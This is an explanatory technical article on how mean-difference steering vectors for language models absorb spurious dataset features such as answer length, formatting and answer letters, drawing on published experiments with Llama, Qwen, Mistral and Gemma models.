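# Spurious dataset features in contrastive steering vectors

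## How a mean-difference vector picks up incidental differences

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state as it generates text, to change how it behaves. Adding a refusal vector should make the model turn down more requests, and subtracting it should make the model turn down fewer. The technique doesn't change the model's weights and usually needs less data than retraining. Safety researchers have used it on traits such as honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

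Researchers usually compute a steering vector by running the model on examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, then subtracting the second set's average activations from the first's. The resulting mean-difference vector contains the behaviour and anything else that was more common in one set than in the other. If the polite examples in a dataset are longer than the rude ones, the "politeness" vector is partly a length vector, and adding it may make answers longer as well as politer. Length is then a spurious feature, a property that differs systematically between the two sets but isn't part of the target behaviour.

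### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of more than a thousand numbers. The model's layers then run in sequence, each adding its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

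Steering works on the activations in the middle of this process. Researchers usually compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The recipe

The standard procedure is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Later work mostly cites the conference version (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which gives the first author's surname as Rimsky.

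1. Collect questions with two answer options, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A consents, option B declines.
2. Turn each question into a contrastive pair by making two copies and appending an answer letter to each. The positive copy ends in the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, the negative copy in the other letter.
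3. Run both copies through the model and record the activation at a chosen layer $L$, at the position of the answer letter. This step is the extraction.
4. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one within each pair and average over all $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a_L(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$.

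5. When the model generates text, add the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ at every token after the user's prompt:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ steers away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them, and layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their datasets had between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour.

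Other papers add the vector differently. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds it at the last token position only. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector to length 1, then sets $\alpha$ in proportion to the size of the activation it is added to. Strength values are therefore not comparable across papers.

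The format uses bare answer letters so that the two copies in a pair share every word of the question and differ in a single token. Subtracting one copy's activations from the other's cancels whatever the copies share, such as the question's topic and length, but it can't cancel the answer letter, which differs in every pair. The claim by Panickssery and colleagues that this format isolates the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables" is therefore only partly right. Their paper also observes that activations in this format always separate according to whether they come from an "A" or a "B". If the behaviour were always under A, a good deal of the vector would represent the letter itself, and steering with it would raise that letter's logit whatever the question. Tan and colleagues randomise the letters for this reason.

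*AmbiSteer* (2026), a project that steers image-and-text models to ask for clarification or list several readings when a question is ambiguous, describes a trade-off between free-text and multiple-choice pairs. Pairs of full written responses resemble the situation in which the vector will later operate, but the two responses may differ in length and wording, and the activation difference may capture these too. Multiple-choice pairs give tighter control, but they require extracting the vector in one format and steering in another.

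Often there are no pairs at all. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted vectors for habits such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, where nobody has a matched version of the same passage without the backtracking. The formula then becomes the mean over one set minus the mean over another:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

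They describe a common heuristic for this case, which is to let $D_+$ be the examples with the behaviour and $D_-$ the entire dataset. This removes what is typical of the dataset as a whole, but not properties that accompany the behaviour. If a fraction $q$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, the overall mean is $q$ times the positive mean plus $(1-q)$ times the negative mean, so subtracting it from the positive mean gives $(1-q)$ times the ordinary mean difference. The resulting vector is shorter but points in the same direction, with the same proportion of contamination.

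### The sum inside the vector

How much of a spurious feature gets in? There is a simple answer if features add linearly, meaning that each property of a text shifts the activation by a fixed displacement, in proportion to how much of the property the text has. Write $d_t$ for the displacement that the target behaviour causes, $d_k$ for the displacement that one unit of some other property $k$ causes, and $\bar f_k^{+}$ and $\bar f_k^{-}$ for the average amount of that property among the positive and negative examples. If all the positives show the behaviour and none of the negatives do, then

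$$v = d_t + \sum_k \left(\bar f_k^{+} - \bar f_k^{-}\right) d_k + \text{noise}$$

The bracket is the imbalance of property $k$. A property that occurs equally often on both sides drops out, however strongly the model represents it. Every other property contributes in proportion to its imbalance and the size of its displacement, so a slight imbalance in a property the model represents strongly can outweigh a large imbalance in one it represents weakly. The calculation treats $d_t$, the term the researcher wanted, like any other term. In the extreme case, where a label coincides with the split into positives and negatives, the vector is roughly the difference between labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) derives this for an entailment task.

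Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the best single vector to add to every negative activation if the aim is to minimise the average squared distance to its positive partner. This holds for the same reason that a mean is the best single guess under squared error. In their experiments, the mean difference also beat the alternatives on most behaviours. On corrigibility questions it reached 90% accuracy, against 82% for a classifier's weights and 68% for the first principal component of the differences (the direction in which they vary most). People cite the theorem in favour of mean differences, but it concerns only the gap between the negatives and positives in the dataset, so if part of that gap is length, the optimal vector closes that part too. Im and Li note that the quality of the vector depends on the quality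 of the data.

Xenos and colleagues tested this mechanism by deliberately adding a spurious feature to the training data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from one group. They used a variant of the plain mean difference, subtracting the average of all the concept-class means from the target concept's mean. The vector trained on the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. The skew lowered the steering score, which combines concept expression, instruction-following and fluency, from 0.565 to 0.306, a loss of 46%. Subtracting the topic component from the skewed vector brought the score back to 0.583. This recovery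 ties the loss to the topic component and rules out the explanation that the skewed data simply contained less information about the concept. However, this is a toy experiment with an unusually heavy skew, and milder imbalances should have smaller effects.

### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a vector for a helpful tone and has collected free-text answers. The numbers in this example are invented, and the directions for tone, length and bullet lists are orthogonal unit vectors. The helpful tone contributes 2.0 along its own direction. The positive answers are on average 40 tokens longer than the negative ones, and each extra token shifts the activation by 0.05 along the length direction. Bullet lists appear in 90% of the positive answers and 10% of the negative ones, and a list shifts the activation by 3.0 along the list direction.

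| Component | Imbalance | Displacement per unit | Contribution to the vector | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 1 (present against absent) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Length | 40 tokens | 0.05 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Bullet lists | 0.8 (90% minus 10%) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42% |

The largest component of this "helpful tone" vector comes from bullet lists. The vector's squared length is 4.0 + 4.0 + 5.76 = 13.76, so its length is 3.71 and its cosine with the target direction is 2.0 / 3.71 = 0.54.

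Changing the steering strength doesn't remove the incidental differences, because it scales every part of the vector equally. At $\alpha = 1$ the vector adds the full target displacement, along with 40 tokens' worth of length and four-fifths of a switch from prose to lists. Making lists equally common on both sides of the dataset instead raises the vector's cosine with the target direction to 0.71, and matching lengths as well raises it to 1.

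These shares describe the vector's geometry. Later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another, so a 42% share for bullet points doesn't mean that bullet points will account for 42% of the change in the output. A large spurious component is a reason to check the output.

Real feature directions are rarely orthogonal, which makes the cosine harder to interpret. Suppose the bullet-list direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the target direction. The same data then gives a vector whose component along the target is 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 2.72, and its cosine with the target rises to 0.67, even though the dataset is just as unbalanced as before. Bullet lists contribute 0.72 of that component. Because the two directions overlap, projecting out the list direction would also remove some of the target.

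### If features do not add

All of this assumes that models encode features linearly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, that models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. He considers the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. He considers the weak version well supported, since probes and interventions have found usable directions for features such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. The counter-evidence he cites includes small networks in which distance along an axis separates different classes, when it should only indicate how much of one feature is present.

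Tan and colleagues caution that a vector's success on inputs close to its training data is evidence only of local linearity, since nearly any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. Using the vector on other inputs requires the directions to hold globally.

The subtraction always yields a vector, but that vector can't always be read as a sum of stable parts. The clearest failure is interaction, where a feature's effect depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose a bullet list shifts the activation by 3.0 in a helpful answer but only by 2.0 in an unhelpful one. Even if exactly half of the examples on each side have lists, lists still contribute 0.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.5 to the vector. Equal counts cancel a feature only when it has the same effect on both sides. Saturation is another failure. Past some strength, pushing further along a direction may change little, and different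 features may saturate at different points, so the mix of effects in the output can change with $\alpha$ even though the mix in the vector doesn't. The additive formula helps identify which imbalances to worry about, but it predicts exact amounts poorly.

### Bias and noise

Adding more pairs, a common fix for a messy vector, reduces noise but not bias. Noise and bias are easy to confuse because both add unwanted components to the vector.

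In the answer-letter example, suppose the letter contributes +3.0 to a pair's difference when the behaviour is under A and −3.0 when it is under B. If a coin flip decides the order for each question, the expected contribution is zero, but a sample will usually have slightly more of one order than the other. The standard error of the average contribution is $3.0/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.3 for 100 pairs, which is tolerable against a target contribution of 2.0. Reducing it to 0.03 with random ordering alone would take 10,000 pairs.

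Now suppose the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A in 60% of the questions. The letter's average contribution is then 0.6 × 3.0 − 0.4 × 3.0 = 0.6. The estimate is 0.6 ± 0.3 with 100 pairs and 0.6 ± 0.03 with 10,000 pairs, so adding data with the same imbalance narrows the spread but doesn't remove the contamination.

Counterbalancing is an easier way to avoid both problems. It shows every question in both orders, once with the behaviour under A and once under B, so +3.0 and −3.0 cancel within the question and leave zero at any sample size, provided the letter has the same effect in both orders. However, counterbalancing only removes the letter's contribution from the vector. Tan and colleagues split their examples equally between the letters and still found that some behaviours were easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

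Panickssery and colleagues are right that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce noise, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) provides a formal counterpart. It analyses the difference between a fixed concept mean and the mean of $N$ randomly drawn examples. All of the variance comes from the random mean, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The total noise can still be large in a wide residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions and a standard error of 0.05 in each, the noise has a typical length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{4096} = 3.2$, which is more than the target in the example above. This noise is spread over thousands of directions, so it adds little to any single unwanted property, and using four times as many pairs would halve its length.

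Some popular quality checks detect noise but not bias. One is to split the pairs into two halves, compute a vector from each and compare them. A high cosine means that there is enough data, but it doesn't rule out a length gap, since both halves have the same one. Braun found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose individual pair differences point in similar directions. Such agreement suggests that the data is consistent, but a spurious feature present in every pair will also produce it.

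### Off-target shifts with other causes

Steering can change a model in unintended ways because of a spurious feature in the dataset, and rebalancing the dataset fixes this. Rebalancing doesn't help if the model represents two concepts along overlapping directions, because even perfect data then yields a vector that changes both. It also doesn't help if the steering is so strong that it damages the model's computation in general.

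Braun uses "entanglement" to mean overlap inside the model. If two feature directions aren't at right angles, moving along one changes the other. He cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Some overlap may come from the concepts themselves, as with toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative. Clean pairs are the natural way to look for entanglement. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, each made from a single prompt in one shared template, with the behaviour expressed or suppressed. It still reports couplings between behaviours. The shared template makes layout and wording unlikely causes, although it can't rule out subtler imbalances.

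A steering vector sometimes elicits a second, untargeted behaviour along with the intended one, and overlap between the vectors for the two behaviours does not always fully explain this. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed from the targeted vector its projection on the untargeted one at every layer, which made the two orthogonal. The modified vector still elicited the intended behaviour, and it also elicited the untargeted one at rates of up to 80%. Later layers may connect the two behaviours, or the single direction extracted for the second may have missed part of how the model represents it.

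It can be hard to tell whether an incidental difference comes from bad data or from a shared representation. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits mean-difference vectors into constituent directions and finds that a vector for unsafe content contains directions for rejection, whose removal changes the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Chat models tend to reject unsafe requests, so unsafe content and rejection occur together in almost any dataset one could collect. Whether the rejection component is spurious depends on how one defines the target behaviour. Someone who wants a vector for recognising danger would call it contamination, while someone who wants the model to behave as it normally does around danger might keep it. This is a good reason to write the definition down before collecting pairs.

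Steering can also damage a model's general capability. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made open-ended answers worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they capped the strength. At multipliers of 1 and −1 the damage was small. On a test of general knowledge, the larger Llama 2 model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the behaviour and the sign. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, treats general capability loss as a separate measurement from effects on behaviours that should stay fixed. It also notes that a common way of scoring steering, by fluency, instruction-following and concept presence, doesn't explicitly test for off-target concepts.

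Contaminated data also makes general damage worse. In the worked example, moving the activation by 2.0 along the target takes a clean vector of length 2.0 but a contaminated vector of length 3.71. The extra 85% pushes the model further from its normal activations without adding any movement along the target. If a model becomes incoherent at moderate steering strength, a poor dataset may be the cause.

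Control vectors help separate these explanations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with other vectors of the same length and with vectors extracted using randomly shuffled positive and negative labels. If a random vector of the same length lowers quality by the same amount, the size of the push is enough to explain the drop. If a shift appears only with the real vector, it could come from the data or from the model's own representation of the concept. The most direct way to tell which is to rebalance the suspected feature in the data and extract the vector again.

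## Answer letters and positions in multiple-choice pairs

The answer letter is a convenient spurious feature to study because a researcher can move the target answer from A to B without changing the question. It still matters in practice. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) steered a model away from social stereotypes with pairs that differ only in the answer letter (A, B or C), using 300 pairs for each kind of bias. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists answer format, length and syntax among the differences that a contrastive vector can capture instead of the intended concept.

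### How the letter gets in

Reading the activation at the answer letter, as CAA does, makes sense because the model's state there seems to prepare the behaviour that follows. When Panickssery and colleagues fixed the letter and let Llama 2 continue, the continuation typically justified the chosen option. The drawback is that the token there is always an "A" or a "B".

Before the first layer, the activation there is only the letter's embedding, the fixed vector that the model assigns to that token. The difference within a pair is then $e_A - e_B$ if the target answer is under A and $e_B - e_A$ if it is under B. If a fraction $p$ of the questions have the target under A, the average difference is

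$$v_0 = (2p - 1)(e_A - e_B)$$

This starting vector contains nothing about the behaviour, because the layers have not yet moved any information from the question to the letter's position. Panickssery and colleagues' plots are consistent with this, since separation by behaviour appears only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation appears suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

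The embedding term vanishes at $p = 0.5$, which is why Tan and colleagues randomised the letters. Panickssery and colleagues mention randomising letters for two of their tests but not for extraction.

The letter can also enter a vector when neither prompt contains an answer. Some researchers read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds. Late layers there already represent the token the model is about to produce, so if the target answer is always under C, the positive activations will contain a push towards C. Researchers can also create this kind of push deliberately. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write multiple-choice questions and took 200 cases whose correct answer was under A. Vectors built from the difference between answer positions could shift the correct answer towards B, though the effect depended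 on the layer and token where they were added.

### Steering that depends on the letter

Tan and colleagues measured how well steering works on individual questions when the answer letters are balanced. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both now several generations old, on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model generated to probe personas and risky dispositions. Each of those has 1,000 questions, and they used 40% to extract the steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test.

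They defined the model's preference for the target answer as the logit of the target letter minus the logit of the other letter. They computed this preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and used its slope as the measure of steerability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure.

The slope is separate from the preference itself. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one question has preferences of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, so its steerability is 1.0. Another question has preferences of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 at the same strengths. The model picks the target answer at all three strengths, but the question is anti-steerable, with a steerability of −0.5, because adding the vector makes that answer less likely.

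On several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the test questions were anti-steerable. Steerability varied widely even within a dataset where its median was high, which was about accepting a change to a neutral goal. On other datasets, such as one about preferring short-term rewards, the questions fell into two clusters. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets and found that the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

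They then split the test questions by the letter that marked the target answer. Average steerability differed greatly between the two halves, even though the extraction data contained both letters equally often. The model was easier to steer towards B on the neutral-goal dataset and towards A on a dataset about self-awareness. The persona datasets have "Yes" and "No" as their options, which gives four combinations of letter and word. On these datasets, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". The splits explained a large share of the variation between questions on some datasets but little on others, so letters are only part of the reason steering is unreliable.

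Tan and colleagues call this pattern steerability bias. It differs from language models' well-known preference for a particular letter before any steering. That preference raises or lowers the whole line, and a researcher can correct it by adding a constant to one letter's logit, but a constant doesn't change the slope.

### A letter component or an uneven response?

Why does a bias survive in balanced data? Let $s_i$ be +1 if question $i$ has its target under A and −1 if it has it under B. Suppose that one unit of steering raises the target answer's preference by $t$ because of its meaning, and raises A relative to B by $b$ whatever the letters stand for. The steerability of the question is then

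$$\text{slope}_i = t + b\,s_i$$

The $b$ terms cancel over a balanced test set, leaving an average slope of $t$, but they don't cancel on any single question. With $t = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, the slope is 1.3 when the target is under A and −0.3 when it is under B. The dataset looks moderately steerable on average, even though steering moves the answers to half of its questions the wrong way.

The vector may still contain a letter component. Balancing should have removed most of it, but some can remain by chance, or because the letter has a larger effect when the target answer is A than when it is B. The direction for the behaviour may also overlap with the directions that later layers use to choose between A and B.

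Alternatively, the vector may have no letter component, but the same push towards a behaviour may raise the logit for "A" more than it would raise the logit for "B". The average slopes for the two letters can't separate these explanations. Slopes of 1.3 for A and 0.3 for B could come from a meaning effect of 0.8 and a letter push of 0.5 towards A, or from a strong response for A and a weak response for B.

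Tan and colleagues suspected that vectors with many anti-steerable examples encode spurious factors, but their measurements are inconclusive. Anti-steerable examples are some evidence for a letter component, since a weak response should bring a slope down towards zero and not below it. The preferred letter also varies between datasets, so a general tendency of the model to respond more in one letter can't fully explain the results. Steering the model on questions whose options are unrelated to the behaviour would be a better test. A letter component would change the gap between A and B on those questions too, whereas an uneven response to the behaviour would not.

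### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

A more direct test for a letter component keeps the vector fixed and changes what the letters mean. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Each contrastive pair keeps the setting and behaviour the same and changes the circumstance.

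The prompt describes the scenario, lists "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:". Gao and colleagues read the activation at the end of this prompt, at a layer about 75% of the way through the model. They used up to 2,048 training pairs for each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected). They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families.

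Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters at test time. For example, A might now mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". A vector meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected" should then raise A relative to B if it encodes the meaning, or C relative to A if it encodes the letters used during extraction. They call the second pattern extraction-index following. They measured both effects as changes in log-likelihood differences and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

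| Meaning of A, B, C at test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original assignment of letters to answers, the effect on the letters and the effect on the meaning are the same by definition. The gain of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer over its alternative by about 100, and would have counted as a success in an ordinary evaluation. After the letters are reassigned, the effect on the old letters stays between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the meaning falls to between −0.97 and 2.18.

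By a rough calculation, a little over three-quarters of the original gain came from the letters. The calculation assumes that the vector has a letter part and a meaning part, that their effects add, and that each part raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount while leaving the third unchanged. A letter effect of 3.6 and a meaning effect of 1.0 then fit the observed averages well. When all three letters change meaning, the predicted averages are 3.1 for the old letters and −0.8 for the meaning, and the observed averages are 3.0 and −0.65. When two letters swap, the predicted averages are 3.6 and 1.0, and the observed averages are 3.6 and 0.9. Individual swaps vary widely around the average, so the split is approximate.

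Gao and colleagues built this vector from questions in which "expected" was always under the letter C, a confound that randomising the letters would have avoided. Their main result therefore shows how badly a fixed assignment can mislead, but it isn't evidence that a vector built from questions with randomised letters would behave the same way.

### Letter or row

In the table above, A is always the first row, B the second and C the third, so the apparent letter effect might be a position effect. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues combined six assignments of meanings, three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, giving 108 conditions for each vector and test pair.

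For example, X might mean expected, Y taboo and Z normal, with the rows in the order Z, X, Y. If the vector from "taboo" to "expected" encodes meaning, it should raise X relative to Y. If it encodes the identifier's place in the sequence X, Y, Z, it should raise Z, the third identifier, relative to X, the first. If it encodes the row, it should raise Y, now in the third row, relative to Z, now in the first.

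| Model | Meaning | Identifier | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The identifier effect was larger than the row effect in every model. It was also larger than the meaning effect in three models, but in Qwen the meaning effect was larger. Qwen's row effect was also substantial, and shuffling the letters while leaving the rows fixed wouldn't remove it.

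The vectors seem to mostly encode the letters A, B and C themselves, and to relate more weakly to their counterparts in other sequences. In Mistral, the identifier effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models represent an abstract idea such as "third option".

The models may have failed to understand the reassigned letters, since their accuracy without steering averaged only 47% to 51%, against 33% for guessing. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only combinations of model, assignment and identifier set in which the model correctly answered at least eight of nine questions about the answer key, and 62 of 72 passed. They also repeated the analysis on 309 pairs that models classified correctly under all six letter assignments. The identifier effect on these pairs was 1.46, still 0.43 above the meaning effect.

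### Depth, position and the part of the vector that acts

The letter effect depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues extracted vectors at four depths, scaled them to the same length, and measured their effects in probabilities, so the results aren't comparable with the numbers above.

| Depth in the model | Effect on the original letters | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
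| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the model, the meaning effect is larger than the letter effect. The letter effect overtakes it by 62.5% depth in Llama and Mistral, and later in Qwen and Gemma. Panickssery and colleagues' preferred layer for standard CAA, 13 of 32, is about 40% of the way through, so a vector from that layer may contain less of the letter the model is about to produce than one from a later layer. It can still contain the letter at which the activation is read, because that letter is present from the first layer.

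The position where the vector is extracted matters even more. When Gao and colleagues extracted it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. But early extraction doesn't solve the problem, because the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and rescaling the vector to its former length didn't restore it. The total change in the answer distribution shrank by more than 90%, mostly because the letter effect was lost, and the remaining vector had very little effect.

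Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the steering vector that shifts the model's preference between answer letters. For each prompt in a training set, they computed the gradient of the logit gap between two letters, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation widens the gap fastest. They then found 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, that capture at least 90% of the squared length of such gradients on separate prompts. They split the steering vector into a part inside the subspace spanned by these directions and a part outside it.

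The part of the vector inside the subspace had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the part outside had the other 84.6% and kept 1.0%. This difference in effect is partly by construction, because the subspace's directions were chosen for moving letter logits. The 15.4% share is more informative, since a random direction in roughly 4,000 dimensions would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in such a small subspace. Random vectors of the same size inside the subspace also had a much weaker letter effect than the real component (0.009 against 0.207), so the component points specifically from the old source letter to the old target letter.

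The letter component has a cosine of only 0.39 with the full vector, yet it produces nearly all of the letter effect. This measurement shows the gap between geometry and output described in the worked example. It also makes Tan and colleagues' result less puzzling, since a small letter component left over after balancing could have a large effect on the choice between A and B.

Removing the component didn't leave a vector with a strong meaning effect. On the same probability scale, the full vector had a meaning effect of 0.018, and the remaining part had one of 0.006, or 0.007 when rescaled to the full vector's length.

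### Tasks and models where meaning wins

Gao and colleagues also found the letter effect when they repeated the test with a version of Inference-Time Intervention, which steers selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) instead of adding one vector to the residual stream. They excluded Llama because the method didn't raise its target score even with the original letters. In the other three models, after the letters were reassigned, the effect on the old letters ranged from 6.26 to 7.34, while the effect on the meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

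Results were more mixed on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect under all five reassignments. But in Qwen the meaning effect was again larger, by an average of 1.97, while the letter effect was larger by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama. Accuracy on the task doesn't obviously explain the difference. Qwen was among the more accurate models, at 61% to 83% without steering, but Gemma reached 64% to 67% and had the strongest letter effect.

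On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people judge bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. This is the clearest evidence against a general rule that vectors from a fixed letter assignment mostly encode letters. But unlike the NormBank experiment, this one paired unrelated actions instead of one behaviour in two circumstances, and it used middle layers for three of the four models. Meaning also had the larger effect on NormBank halfway through the models, so depth may explain part of the difference between the two results. Repeating the Social Chemistry 101 experiment at 75% depth would help test this.

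### Extracting under every assignment

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of varying the letters during extraction. They extracted a vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six vectors and scaled the result to the original vector's length. They then reran all 108 conditions.

| Model | Identifier effect minus meaning effect, fixed letters | Same, all six assignments |
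|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The mixed vector shifted the balance from the letter towards meaning in every model. Meaning now outweighed the letter in Llama and Gemma, while the letter kept a small advantage in Mistral. The test used the same six assignments that went into the vector, so it doesn't show how the vector would do with a different answer format. There is some encouraging evidence from a test in which the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected". The mixed vector raised the target answer by 3.91 there, compared with 2.85 for the fixed one.

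On the original test, however, with the letters as they were in the first extraction, the gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26. The remaining gain is close to the 1.0 that the rough calculation above attributed to meaning, so most of the lost gain probably had nothing to do with social norms. Someone who chose between the two vectors by their scores on questions in the extraction format would pick the worse one.

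Mixing the letters didn't make the vector sensitive to circumstances, either. A steering vector pushes every scenario towards the same label, whether or not the label fits. Gao and colleagues checked whether steering helped the models rank two versions of a scenario correctly, such as the engineer and the chef. Both the fixed and the mixed vector made the ranking 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points worse than random vectors did.

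### What happens to the published vectors

Gao and colleagues also reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on Llama 2 Chat and swapped the A and B labels in the test questions. After the swap, the hallucination and refusal vectors had between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original effect. This is reassuring about the average effect, because a vector that mainly carried a fixed letter would be unlikely to keep its effect after the swap if most test questions originally had the target answer under that letter.

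However, the swap is a weak test for the bias that Tan and colleagues found. If the target is under A in half of the test questions, swapping the labels only exchanges the two halves, so the average slope stays at $t$ however large $b$ is. Reporting the slope separately for each letter avoids this problem and needs no extra model runs.

A vector can also pass the letter swap without changing the model's free-form answers. The refusal vector produced large multiple-choice gains in both sizes of Llama 2, at 3.76 and 2.80, but it did not increase refusals in free-form answers, according to ratings by three language-model judges. In Panickssery and colleagues' own scores, the smaller model's free-form refusal rating also barely changed, at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 for strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The sycophancy vector didn't raise the multiple-choice score, but it made free-form answers more sycophantic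 by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. Only the hallucination vector had a positive average effect in both formats, and in the smaller model its effect on free-form answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

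## Labels that coincide with the answer the model already prefers

Some confounds depend on how the model responds to the dataset, so a researcher can't spot them by reading it, as they could an unbalanced answer letter. The same dataset can be balanced for one model and badly confounded for another. For example, a model may output one particular label on the questions it answers correctly. A vector built from its successes and failures can then largely steer it towards that label. Similarly, if a model assigns higher probability to true answers, a vector built from true and false answers can largely steer it towards whatever it was already likely to say.

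*COMPASS* (2026) steers attention heads along the difference between mean activations on correct and incorrect samples. It reports that correct answers mostly begin with the token "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Part of this direction could therefore be a preference for one way of opening a reply.

### When success means one label

Yuan and Vlachos studied the label version of this problem in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. In their task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if it conflicts with it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

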